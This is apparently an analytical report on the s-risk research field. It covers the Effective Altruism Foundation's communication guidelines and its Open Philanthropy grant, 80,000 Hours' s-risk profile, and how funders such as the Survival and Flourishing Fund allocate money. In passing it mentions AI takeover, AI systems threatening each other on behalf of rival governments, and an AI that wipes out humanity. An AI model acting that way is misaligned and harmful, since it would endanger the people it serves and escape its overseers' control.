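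On October 31, 2019, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had been explicitly or implicitly conditional on the guidelines. He also asked whether anyone there had told EAF that writing them would make a grant more likely or larger, and whether Beckstead had been acting for Open Philanthropy or privately. A communications officer replied briefly to this message and a follow-up. Knutsson (2019) didn't publish the replies because he hadn't received permission, but by his account the officer's only substantive point was that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page.

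Knutsson put similar questions to Torges at EAF in November. According to Knutsson's (2019) summary of the exchange, Torges first replied that he couldn't share further information and then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging on the issue. These refusals are unhelpful, but they aren't admissions, since organisations often decline to discuss grant negotiations, especially with someone who has just accused them of corrupting research.

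Open Philanthropy said on the grant page that it meant to influence EAF's approach to longtermism, but it didn't mention the guidelines or any condition.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) own statements are better evidence than Knutsson's conversation that it expected careful communication to bring in money. In its plans for 2020, published in December 2019, EAF wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. The guidelines also listed better access to large donors among their likely benefits.

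These documents also partly clarify Beckstead's role. EAF said it had developed the guidelines with him while he was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, and the notes to EAF's own document credit him with the examples about violence. Anyone who wanted to share his guidelines had to write to an Open Philanthropy address, so calling this a private project would be odd. But the documents don't show whether he asked EAF to discourage pessimism or to recommend his dissertation.

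There was probably no undisclosed deal. EAF said it had spent four years trying to get closer to the longtermists who worked on existential risks, and that their feedback had already persuaded it to do less public moral advocacy and more research. Open Philanthropy worried about how s-risk groups communicated, so it would naturally have been more willing to fund one that had promised to be careful, even without making this an explicit condition. Still, an organisation that knows what a prospective funder wants may feel much the same pressure as if the funder had made it a written condition.

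Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy set a condition, but the question still matters, because a condition would mean that it had paid a group to say less about a moral view and had not disclosed this.

The episode makes Open Philanthropy's remark about "counterproductive" work easier to understand. The funder probably feared that readers would turn against efforts to prevent extinction, since that is the main danger described in the guidelines its own grant investigator helped develop. Reputation was also a concern, and Beckstead warned that extremism could damage the whole movement's ability to do good.

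### Was it a fair trade?

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) presented the guidelines as a mutual effort that would benefit both sides. It published its own guidelines in December 2019, after some community members had asked for transparency. EAF also listed its handling of the guidelines among its mistakes that year, saying it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner.

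In the comments on that announcement, one reader was pleased to learn about Beckstead's half of the arrangement but found the trade "a bit asymmetric". The reader argued that people who value happiness as well as preventing suffering should already think s-risks are terrible, so mentioning them is hardly a sacrifice, whereas suffering-focused writers were supposed to cite arguments against their own moral views and soften their arguments against other people's views. EAF had already confirmed that Beckstead's guidelines gave flawed futures and s-risks as examples of what to mention, but not suffering-focused views.

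The reader thought that the arrangement could help s-risk research but hurt anyone who wanted to promote suffering-focused ethics, and that perhaps each should have its own organisation. CRS, which puts more emphasis on moral philosophy, started the next year, and this dispute may or may not have had anything to do with it.

EAF answered that both documents asked people to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to the other side. It also thought that balanced writing would make suffering-focused ethics more convincing to effective altruists, though it was less sure about other audiences. EAF said that feedback on the guidelines had been largely positive, but this isn't strong evidence because, as it admitted, it hadn't collected feedback systematically. It promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and to drop them if they worked badly.

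The reader agreed with these points but still thought the two sides dealt with each other's concerns differently. The exchange might be fair anyway. Someone who expects astronomical suffering but even more happiness might not otherwise discuss the suffering, so asking them to discuss it is a substantive request.

Besides money, EAF's new relationships gave it access to AI researchers. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 AI safety and strategy researchers, from organizations including DeepMind and OpenAI. Torges told Knutsson that Beckstead had invited some of the guests. The participants estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. EAF was a small group that wanted AI researchers to take its ideas seriously, so this access was probably worth some restraint in its essays.

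The arrangement was worse for people in Knutsson's position. EAF acknowledged that it couldn't speak for everyone with suffering-focused views, but it still asked independent writers to follow the guidelines, saying their behaviour would affect how much the other side cooperated. A philosopher with no interest in AI workshops or Open Philanthropy's money would bear much of the burden and get few of the benefits.

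### What became of the guidelines

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), as the group was by then called, postponed the review planned for the end of 2020 by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. It later extended its commitment to at least the end of 2022. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR admitted that it hadn't been able to work on the question as much as it wanted, and planned a more thorough effort for 2022. CLR had discussed the guidelines with Open Philanthropy before the extension, but it published no assessment of whether they had prevented any harm or discouraged any useful work.

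There is no sign that the thorough review took place. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* mentions neither the review nor the guidelines. Nor do CLR's annual reviews for 2023, written by Clifton, its executive director at the time, and for 2025. Vollmer had left the staff in June 2020, and Torges left in 2023. CLR's current *About us* page emphasises cooperation and a pluralistic approach to values but doesn't mention any guidelines. The commitment may have lapsed at the end of 2022 or may continue informally, but CLR hasn't announced either.

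In its review of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk described its community's growth as modest and said its caution in communicating about s-risks limited its outreach tools. It expected growth to stagnate unless it found some form of mass outreach within effective altruism.

CLR also said it saw "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful", and that much of its research therefore remained unpublished. It didn't say what the harm would be. It may have had the same fear about readers as in 2019, or worried about giving ideas to people who would threaten others with the worst outcomes they could think of.

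CLR admitted that this secrecy makes "a coherent and informative public review of our research progress difficult". Open Philanthropy's staff could talk to the researchers and ask for drafts, but most individual donors can't, so they have to trust both that the unpublished research is good and that publishing it would be dangerous.

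## 80,000 Hours: a cautious recommendation

80,000 Hours published Benjamin Hilton's profile of s-risks on September 16, 2022. The profile is only a few pages long, but 80,000 Hours has more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers, so it is probably the first outside opinion that many people find when they are considering whether to work on s-risks.

### The rating

80,000 Hours rates work on s-risks as "sometimes recommended" because it thinks the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future but knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problems.

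A shortage of opportunities could mean that there are few jobs, in which case a new funder could help by paying for more. It could also mean that there are few good ideas about what another person should do, in which case money wouldn't help much until someone had better ones. Hilton doesn't say which he means, but it's probably both, since he describes the research as being at an early stage.

He gives no source for his estimate that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks. If there are 50 and the field grows by a fifth in a year, it will add ten jobs. If 80,000 Hours recommended the field without reservation and one in a thousand of its subscribers applied, 500 people would compete for those jobs. The field's small size makes it hard to join, but it is also the best reason to do so, because each person hired would increase the workforce by 2%, compared with 0.1% in AI alignment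 and control, where 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work.

80,000 Hours labels the profile "exploratory" rather than "in-depth". Many of its profiles summarise a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability separately, but Hilton's doesn't, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributed to the rating. Even when 80,000 Hours has scored all three, it doesn't rank problems by the scores alone. When OmariZi, an EA Forum user, asked why 80,000 Hours recommended work on factory farming less than work on other problems, the reply was that it rated factory farming about as neglected and solvable as AI risk, but thought the scale of AI risk was 100 to 1,000 times larger. The ranking was also partly "an overall judgement call".

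"Sometimes recommended" is also a very broad label, so the sentence explaining the rating is more informative than the rating itself. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, an old reference site, 80,000 Hours was already using the label in 2016, when it fully recommended only AI risk, promoting effective altruism and research on priorities. Everything else it had rated was "sometimes recommended", down to health in the developing world, which it considered over a thousand times less promising than AI risk.

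### Reasons for concern and restraint

Hilton thinks s-risk research fills a gap, because most work on existential risks puts no special emphasis on extreme suffering.

He gives three main reasons to worry about such suffering. If humanity survives, it will probably keep advancing its technology and eventually settle space, so the future could be good or bad on an astronomical scale. More advanced technology also lets people do more, including creating more suffering if they want to. Finally, slavery, factory farming and the suffering of wild animals are precedents.

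Factory farming, like slavery, causes suffering as a side effect. Hilton adds that humanity today is almost completely insensitive to animal welfare and may be no more sensitive to the welfare of digital minds.

His most concrete example of an outcome worse than extinction is a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship. New surveillance technology, weapons or AI could concentrate power among those who control them, and people might suffer under the resulting regime indefinitely. S-risk researchers often worry about even worse outcomes, such as a dictatorship like this settling space.

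On the other hand, Hilton guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, and gives this as part of the reason 80,000 Hours focuses more on extinction. He gives no number, and immediately adds that the subject is so neglected that it's hard to know. The closest figure is in another of his profiles for 80,000 Hours, *Factory farming*, which cites a very rough estimate of a 1 in 330 chance that a stable totalitarian regime will arise in the next 100 years. That isn't an estimate for s-risks, since such a regime might still be better than extinction, and s-risks could also arise without one.

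Hilton also suggests that there may be strong incentives to prevent s-risks, and that agents in general seem to strive for happiness and avoid suffering. He is not very confident in this argument. He notes that it's unclear whether life has improved over history, and he mentions DiGiovanni's discussion of an asymmetry in the opposite direction, in which a flourishing future may be harder to achieve than a terrible one because it may need several things at once, such as happiness, justice and beauty.

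Another problem with the argument from what agents want is that it only applies to agents with some power. A hen also tries to avoid suffering, but she has no control over how the farm is run. Wanting to avoid suffering also makes agents vulnerable to deliberate threats, since nobody would gain anything by threatening torture if nobody minded it. The argument is more convincing as a reason to expect powerful people to look after themselves.

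S-risks are also hard to compare with extinction because both could happen together. In a footnote, Hilton describes an AI system that wipes out humanity and continues to develop technology in a world where animals or digital minds can still suffer. Preventing this would prevent human extinction and perhaps an s-risk.

Hilton tells readers that humanity could survive and still have a terrible future, but does not argue that such a future is likely. This is in keeping with Beckstead's communication guidelines, which 80,000 Hours had endorsed.

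### Advice for people who want to help

Hilton distinguishes two ways of reducing s-risks. Narrow interventions try to make a particular technology safer, especially very powerful AI. Broad interventions improve the conditions in which people will use all such technologies. His example is international cooperation, which would reduce the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture.

Most people in the field do neither of these things yet, and instead study the risks and possible remedies or encourage others to work on the subject. Because so little is known, Hilton thinks this is reasonable and considers it particularly important to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantive.

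Acting too early could easily make things worse. For example, someone who believes that AI systems are suffering might campaign to free them before thinking through what follows if the systems have feelings and what follows if they don't. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* points out that if they don't, freeing them could lead to an existential catastrophe for no benefit. If they do, it might be wiser to delay building them.

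AI safety has many more jobs than s-risk research, but Hilton warns that only some AI safety work seems directly relevant to s-risks. He picks out work on how AI systems interact with each other and with people, and on preventing mistakes in their design or operation from having extremely bad consequences. This includes cooperative AI, which tries to prevent systems that seem safe individually from producing bad outcomes together. For example, making AIs follow instructions more reliably doesn't stop two of them from threatening each other if they work for rival governments. An AI safety researcher who also cares about s-risks would probably do better to choose one of these topics than to change fields.

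Hilton gives little guidance on who should work on s-risks. In an earlier EA Forum post about less explored problems, 80,000 Hours described the ideal person for such work as self-motivated, creative and willing to "chart the waters for others". They might have to create their own job, and would have to decide for themselves which jobs are worth having, even if most others in the area disagreed.

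This is demanding advice for a recent graduate. But 80,000 Hours explains alongside its main list of problems that personal fit matters a lot, because someone may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better. Working on s-risks could therefore be the best choice for a few unusual people, even if 80,000 Hours is right to steer most of its readers elsewhere.

### What happened to the label

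The same EA Forum post listed s-risks among the "potential highest priorities". 80,000 Hours had compiled the list from six advisers' suggestions and its own research and judgement. It thought these problems might be as pressing as its top ones but hadn't investigated them enough to know. Many of its advisers guessed that 5–20% of effective altruism's resources should ideally go to issues that the movement had mostly ignored, and 80,000 Hours believed the actual share was well below this.

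In 2022, 80,000 Hours' list of world problems called s-risks a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. By 2025 Hilton's profile rated them "sometimes recommended", and in 2026 they are one of six "emerging priorities". These labels probably don't show a gradual demotion, because the first and last are headings on a list of problems, while the second is a rating in a profile. A problem can be a potential top priority even if it has few openings today.

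There's also little sign that 80,000 Hours has reconsidered the subject since 2022. Its *Topic archive* marks revised articles, such as the profile on catastrophic pandemics, as "(Updated)". In November 2026, the archive listed Hilton's profile only under September 2022, without that mark. Somebody may have made small changes, but the main arguments and the estimate of fewer than 50 people are probably four years old.

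80,000 Hours' *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* (2024) included s-risks among six suggestions, in no particular order. The newsletter said they were not "such a remote possibility" that they could be ignored. It was using the broad definition of an s-risk, so this doesn't contradict Hilton's guess that s-risks in the narrow sense have a very low probability. The newsletter also warned that areas like these "might be full of dead ends", but said one of them could well be the best option for someone with the right mindset who found a way to contribute.

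80,000 Hours moved s-risks to "emerging priorities" in June 2025. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes them as one of several topics that are speculative now but could become critical as AI develops. Another is gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over the economy and government. 80,000 Hours gave no new argument about s-risks. It had decided two months earlier to focus on the transition to AI systems with general, human-like abilities, and it was rearranging its whole list to match. It also merged its separate categories of problems into a single ranking.

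Some of the other changes that month affected s-risks indirectly. 80,000 Hours removed global priorities research from the list because it was hard to compare with problems such as pandemics, but kept s-risks, even though the earlier EA Forum post had described s-risk research as a subset of global priorities research. It also replaced its entry on stable totalitarianism with one on AI-enabled power grabs and put it near the top. The new entry covers more than perpetual dictatorships, but it means that work on them, Hilton's main example of an outcome worse than extinction, is now close to a top priority under a different name.

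A copy of 80,000 Hours' list in Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) ranks "Emerging Challenges", the group that includes s-risks, fourth, ahead of great power conflict and factory farming. This doesn't show that 80,000 Hours thinks s-risks are more pressing than factory farming, because the group's position could be mostly due to two other problems in it, digital minds and gradual disempowerment. The current career guide gives those two and AI tools for governance, but not s-risks, as examples of emerging issues that the right person could help to pioneer. 80,000 Hours is also "pretty sure" that the exact order of its list is wrong in some ways.

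The focus on AI may still help work on s-risks, which fall within the part of the list that 80,000 Hours still works on. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI and expects its views on them to become outdated. Its archive has 11 items on s-risks: Hilton's profile, the 2024 newsletter and nine podcast episodes, five of them from March 2025 or later. Judging by their titles, all nine episodes are mainly about something else, such as AI takeovers or, in 2018, how to feed everyone through a nuclear winter.

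### Comparison with digital minds and factory farming

80,000 Hours gives digital minds the same rating as s-risks and uses the same sentence about the lack of opportunities to explain it. Fenwick (2024), in *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?*, added that the issue wasn't among the top problems because it was an emerging challenge "without a full field devoted to it". Bella Forristal told listeners to the audio version of Fenwick's article that this status means the problem is important but less clearly understood than AI safety or pandemics, with less developed solutions. She said a newcomer might have an outsized influence, but progress may be hard and there are often few jobs.

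| | S-risks | Digital minds | Factory farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of profile | Exploratory | In-depth | In-depth |
| People working on it | Fewer than 50 | A few dozen | About 3,000 |
| Scale | Not rated | Extremely large | 1.6–4.5 trillion animals killed a year |
| Solvability | Not rated | Building a field seems tractable, but some of the philosophy may not be | Moderately tractable |
| Place on the site in November 2026 | Emerging priority | Emerging priority | Core problem |

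The first two profiles differ mainly in how much argument supports them. Fenwick discusses theories of consciousness, ways of testing AI systems and proposed policies, and gives rough probabilities. Fenwick thinks it makes sense to put at least 5% on the possibility of conscious digital minds, and personally puts at least 50% on it.

Choices people make now about digital minds could affect those minds for thousands or millions of years, but Fenwick puts the chance that the benefits of today's work will last that long at no more than 1 in 1,000. Even so, Fenwick thinks the expected value of this work could match that of at least some work on existential risks, because there could be so many digital minds. Hilton doesn't estimate how likely the benefits of s-risk work are to last, although the case for doing that work now depends just as much on lasting effects.

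The two subjects also overlap. In one of Fenwick's scenarios, people who fear being manipulated train AI systems never to claim sentience. The systems suffer immensely, the economy comes to depend on them, and by the time anyone notices, change is so expensive that the suffering continues for hundreds of years. With enough systems, this would be an incidental s-risk. Fenwick also lists research questions that someone could start on now, such as how to assess AI systems for consciousness and whether efforts to align them raise ethical problems. A reader worried about s-risks may well find more to do in this profile than in Hilton's.

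It's much clearer what works against factory farming than what works against s-risks. Around 90% of companies keep their promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. According to 80,000 Hours, one campaign for such promises cost around $85 million over ten years and has spared about a billion hens from cages. That works out to less than nine cents per hen, and nobody can make a similar calculation for s-risks.

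An older version of 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* also had the "sometimes recommended" rating, but for a different reason. It said 80,000 Hours would love to see more people working on factory farming, but that they might do even more good on a top priority. It didn't mention a shortage of opportunities. Hilton's newer version is in-depth and calls factory farming "a highly pressing problem overall", so 80,000 Hours does sometimes revisit a subject and reach a more definite view, and it could do the same for s-risks.

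80,000 Hours doesn't put factory farming first, despite the better evidence, because it cares so much about the long-term future. Hilton guesses that work on factory farming has no substantial effect on the very long term. 80,000 Hours also says it is relatively open to problems where it is very uncertain what to do, or even whether the work has much impact. An adviser who insisted on evidence of results would probably drop s-risks from the list and move factory farming up.

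Hilton expects cheaper ways of making meat to replace factory farming eventually, because growing whole animals is inefficient, and he thinks people's values may then change accordingly. If he's right, factory farming is a weaker precedent for astronomical suffering than his s-risk profile suggests, because the economic pressure that created it will also end it. But this depends on having a cheaper way to get the same product without the suffering, and nobody knows whether there will be an equivalent for the work digital workers do. If the most productive software happens to suffer, economic pressure will keep the suffering going.

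### Other career advisers

Probably Good, a non-profit career adviser that 80,000 Hours recommends to people interested in a wider range of problems, doesn't seem to have published a view on s-risks. Its announcement *From biosecurity to mental health* lists new overviews of biosecurity, mental health, economic growth, AI safety and effective giving. The omission of s-risks doesn't necessarily reflect a negative view, since an overview of career paths wouldn't be much use in a field with so few jobs.

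CLR and CRS also advise people on careers. They know the field far better than a general adviser could, but they want recruits, so their advice isn't a substitute for an outside opinion.

80,000 Hours may therefore be the only outside career adviser with a published assessment of s-risks, and its assessment isn't fully independent of the largest funder's. 80,000 Hours says Coefficient Giving is one of the main sources of research and advice it uses to compare problems, and Coefficient has also been its largest donor. There is no evidence that this influenced Hilton's profile. But if 80,000 Hours and Coefficient are both lukewarm about s-risks, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately.

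## Other funders, donors and charity reviewers

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has given CLR almost three times what Open Philanthropy gave CLR's parent organisation in 2019. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects and evaluates applications for donors who then pay for the grants themselves.

### SFF's grants to CLR

SFF has recommended $3,107,000 for CLR over four rounds, always for general support. All but $155,000 of it came from Tallinn.

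| Round | Amount for CLR | Total for the round | CLR's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | $1,218,000 | $9.6 million | 12.7% |
| First half of 2023 | $1,327,000 | $20.1 million | 6.6% |
| 2025 | $200,000 | $34.3 million | 0.6% |
| 2026 | $362,000 | $63.6 million | 0.6% |

The totals for 2021 and 2023 are sums of the individual grants on SFF's list. In 2021 only the Long-Term Future Fund received more than CLR, and in 2023 CLR was the fourth-largest recipient. CLR then received nothing until 2025, and since then its share has been below 1%.

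SFF publishes amounts but no reasons, so the drop is hard to interpret. CLR may have asked for less. SFF also changes its evaluators regularly, so a small group's income can fall just because an evaluator who liked its work didn't take part in the next round.

Competition for SFF grants has increased. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who evaluated applications in three rounds, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy ones in 2021. By 2025 there were more good applicants than ever, and many were growing beyond what SFF could support. CLR could therefore have received much less in 2025 than in 2021 even if the evaluators thought just as highly of it.

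The 2026 grant includes $155,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for Open Philanthropy's grant to EAF. He supported dozens of other organisations in the same round, so this doesn't show that he has a view on CLR. Still, some of his money has gone to s-risk groups despite his wish to avoid small, strange causes, perhaps because SFF's evaluators do most of the assessment for him. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn set up SFF largely so that other people would make the decisions and he wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was trying to raise money.

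SFF lists no grant to CRS, which may never have applied. Size alone can't be the reason, since some of SFF's grants are as small as $4,000.

### How one enthusiast can decide a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes how the fund evaluates applicants. Each evaluator, or "recommender", estimates how much good additional money would do at each organisation that has applied. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, allocating money according to each one's priorities. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their estimates, and the algorithm runs again. Donors decide how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

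SFF says this procedure generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite all of them. In a made-up example, three recommenders have $100,000 each and rate how much good four projects would do with that sum.

| | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Project B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Project C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
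| Project D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each recommender spends their whole budget on their favourite project, so A, B and C get $100,000 each, although two of the three recommenders have a low opinion of each one. D gets nothing, but a committee that went by average ratings would fund D first.

CLR may have benefited from this in 2023. That round had six recommenders, and if they had controlled equal amounts, each would have had about $3.3 million. One recommender could have funded CLR's entire grant with 40% of that. SFF didn't publish which recommenders backed which projects, so all six may have liked CLR.

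This way of giving suits a small and unusual field. It is a form of hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few may succeed greatly. A committee that needs broad agreement will tend to reject such projects, including the few that would have succeeded.

But the most enthusiastic of six people is quite likely to be too optimistic. The procedure also gives sceptics little power. If recommenders 2 and 3 thought that project A was harmful and rated it minus 10, recommender 1 could still give it $100,000. This matters for s-risk work because Open Philanthropy worried that such work might do harm, not only that it might fail.

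SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a grant, but this doesn't block it. In 2025, at least two recommenders disowned a grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which was still due to get $667,000. Nobody publicly disowned CLR's grants in 2023 or 2025. This is mild evidence that the recommenders didn't consider CLR harmful, though some may have had private doubts.

The 2025 grant doesn't seem to have depended on one strong supporter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by source. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups, the Main, Fairness and Freedom Tracks. SFF also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's estimates.

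| Source | Amount for CLR | Everything it recommended | CLR's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $0 | $14.97 million | 0% |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $0 | $1.8 million | 0% |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $83,000 | $13.99 million | 0.6% |
| Simulated average | $117,000 | $3.58 million | 3.3% |

CLR did much better under the simulated average than with any of the real groups. It was probably closer to project D, in that several people thought it was fairly good but nearly all of them preferred to spend their own share on something else. A few very high ratings could also have raised the average, but anyone who rated CLR that highly would probably have given it more money directly.

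Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of very powerful AI could go well or badly, had the opposite pattern. It received money from all three tracks and the simulated average, but the total was only $103,000, about half of CLR's. The size of an SFF grant is therefore a poor guide to how many evaluators supported it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists organisations that would have received more if the 2025 budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. Forethought would have received another $170,000 from the larger increase, but CLR isn't on the list. CLR might still have received more, because the list omits any increase that is both under $100,000 and under a tenth of what the organisation asked for. If CLR had kept its 0.6% share, it would have received about $87,000 of the extra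 $15 million, which might have been too little to list.

None of these figures reflect a long investigation of CLR. Mowshowitz spent well over the required hours on his rounds and still could not look seriously into every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Some recommenders who gave CLR nothing may barely have looked at it.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was another possible source of money, especially for individuals. It belonged to EA Funds, which runs several funds that pool donations and let specialists choose the grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund made 327 grants, worth about $12 million, over the previous 16 months. It approved 37% of all applications.

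It is hard to find out how much of this went to s-risk work. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) announced in *July 2021* that grantees no longer had to agree to a public report. In the 16 months to April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish one. The descriptions that are published don't have to mention s-risks.

The LTFF was less independent of SFF than it looks. SFF lists three grants from Tallinn to the LTFF between 2021 and 2023, totaling about $2.8 million. A researcher whom SFF turned down and the LTFF accepted might still have received some of Tallinn's money, though different people would have made the decision.

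In 2026 the fund's managers decided to step back. They explain in *Closing the LTFF* that donors had trusted them personally to spend the money as intended, so they thought it right to close the fund. EA Funds replaced it in August with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new, full-time team. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund concentrates on technical AI safety and AI governance. It will also consider grants on digital sentience and "flourishing futures", but expects these to be a small minority.

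CLR's research on emergent misalignment would fit the new fund's main focus. CLR's work on preventing conflict between AI systems might also fit, since the fund covers how to govern a world that already has AI with general, human-like abilities. CRS's work on moral philosophy would be much less likely to win the fund's support.

Donors who want someone else to choose where their money goes now have less guidance. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give more than $1 million a year, is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which accepted smaller donations. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, reports this closure and the LTFF's in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It examined the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it, but says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it hasn't yet evaluated the replacement.

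### Reviewers who publish their reasons

An EA Forum user who writes as Larks reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021 to help other donors choose where to give. Larks then stopped, partly because of conflicts of interest and the time the reviews took, and had also come to doubt that they could do much for small donors.

Larks argued that a small donation hardly changes what a big organisation can spend if large funders already support it, because those funders will give less. If they have rejected it, a small donor who supports it has a high chance of being wrong. And if they have never heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help either. One person replied that Larks's reviews might now matter most for changing the large funders' minds.

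CLR doesn't fit this scheme well. Open Philanthropy knew it well, supported it once and published no reason for what happened afterwards. Tallinn has supported it repeatedly. If he were willing to cover whatever CLR still needed, an individual's $10,000 donation would mostly reduce the amount he gave. But CLR probably can't rely on him to do that, because his grants have varied more than sixfold in size.

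Larks's point about rejected organisations also works best when the donor and the funder want the same things. Suppose a large funder turned CLR down because the funder didn't give suffering special weight. A donor with suffering-focused ethics could reasonably ignore that decision. But if the funder had read CLR's unpublished research and found it weak, the same donor should take the rejection seriously. Donors can't tell these cases apart when funders keep their reasons private.

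Mowshowitz agrees that obvious opportunities that still lack money are often ones others have looked at and passed over. He advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, and thinks they should especially favor work they understand that doesn't fit big funders' mission statements well. Someone who knows CLR's researchers may be in this position, but most donors are not.

Mowshowitz doesn't include CLR among the organisations he lists for alignment research or for decision theory, where it would fit best. The omission is hard to interpret. He warns that a group's absence isn't a verdict against it, because he may have lacked time or information, or the group may have asked to be left out. However, he also silently omits organisations he considers a poor use of additional money even within their own field. His main interest is stopping AI from killing everyone, so he might not have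 put much effort into assessing a group with a different focus.

Mowshowitz's comments on similar research are more informative. Focal, a group at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, studies how game theory could help autonomous AI agents cooperate. Mowshowitz recommends it with low confidence, though that is still high praise by his standards. He expects sufficiently capable AIs to be able to act together as if they were a single agent, and thinks people shouldn't need to work out the game theory for them in advance. He also worries about researchers "doing decision theory into the void", writing papers that nobody reads or acts on.

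Focal told him that it is also interested in the period before AI becomes superintelligent, when the starting conditions could matter a lot. CLR could give a similar answer. A surrogate goal, for example, helps only if an AI has it before someone makes a threat. A very capable AI might give itself one in time, but earlier systems might need their designers to build one in, and those designers would have to know about the idea and want to use it.

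The worry about the void is therefore more serious for CLR than the worry that AIs will solve the problem themselves. CLR has had some contact with AI companies, whose researchers attended its 2019 workshop, but attending did not commit them to training their models differently.

Even so, Mowshowitz supports this kind of theoretical work in general, because few people do it and real progress would be very valuable. He says the Topos Institute, which applies mathematics to AI alignment, will probably achieve nothing but has a high upside and very little downside. It would be harder to say that s-risk work has little downside, since some people who have examined it think the downside could be significant.

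A donor can also agree that s-risks are important and neglected but still give to ordinary AI safety. If controllable AI systems would probably also treat other sentient beings decently, keeping AI under control removes much of the danger. Some danger would remain, for example from conflict between AI systems or from cruel people in charge of them. Such a donor may also support campaigns to slow down or pause AI development, because they could give people more time to work on both AI safety and s-risks.

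The remaining danger could still be a better use of extra money because it is more neglected. If it is a tenth as important as losing control of AI, just as tractable, and gets a hundredth of the money, an extra dollar does ten times as much good there.

SFF gave about $29 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and CLR's $200,000 was 0.7% of that. If SFF were the only funder and CLR the only group working on s-risks, this share would be about right for someone who thinks s-risks matter 0.7% as much as the rest of AI safety, after allowing for tractability. Neither assumption is true, but the calculation shows that a small share isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks s-risks are a tenth as important as the rest of AI safety would want to give them far more.

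### Money under other names

Outside donors also fund work on some of the questions s-risk researchers study, without using the term "s-risk". In 2026 SFF recommended $457,000 for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which tries to make language models more considerate towards animals. CLR got almost $100,000 less in the same round. SFF had earlier recommended $379,000 for the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies and $50,000 for the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to extend moral concern to animals and digital minds.

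Coefficient Giving's chief executive has welcomed Forethought's big-picture research on AI, and a donor who wants to know how the long-term future could go badly may find Forethought a more familiar choice than CLR. But Forethought studies good futures as well as terrible ones, so someone who wants to prevent the worst outcomes may prefer CLR, which works on little else.

Longview's Digital Sentience Fund supports work on whether software could be sentient and what to do about it. In the comments on *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, one person endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund. They expected it to pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused efforts to build the field. They would have preferred projects chosen by working backwards from a goal, such as preventing an AI takeover or making the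 long-term future go well if no takeover happens. They were "only barely positive" about the fund, but said they held this view weakly and hadn't really looked into it.

A donor worried about s-risks might have a similar complaint. Research on whether today's chatbots have feelings could be valuable for its own sake and still do little to prevent astronomical suffering centuries from now. The donor would want to know how a project is supposed to affect the much larger numbers of digital minds that may exist later. Building up the field might help, since governments and companies would then have experts to consult when the question becomes urgent, but this benefit is indirect and hard to measure.

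Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors. It may support s-risk researchers without outsiders knowing, so public grant lists probably understate how much the field receives.

Donors who care specifically about s-risks are probably most needed for work that doesn't fit into any other cause area, such as much of CRS's moral philosophy and research on which of the very worst outcomes are most likely. A philosopher at CRS has far fewer funding options than an AI researcher at CLR, who could apply to many of the funders that support AI safety.

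### Is money the constraint?

SFF's 2026 grant would cover about 90% of the $400,000 that CLR aimed to raise for the year. But CLR can't have known about the grant when it made the appeal, and the difference between SFF's grants in 2023 and 2025 is almost three times that target. With income this unpredictable, CLR would have trouble promising anyone several years of employment, even if it had enough money on average.

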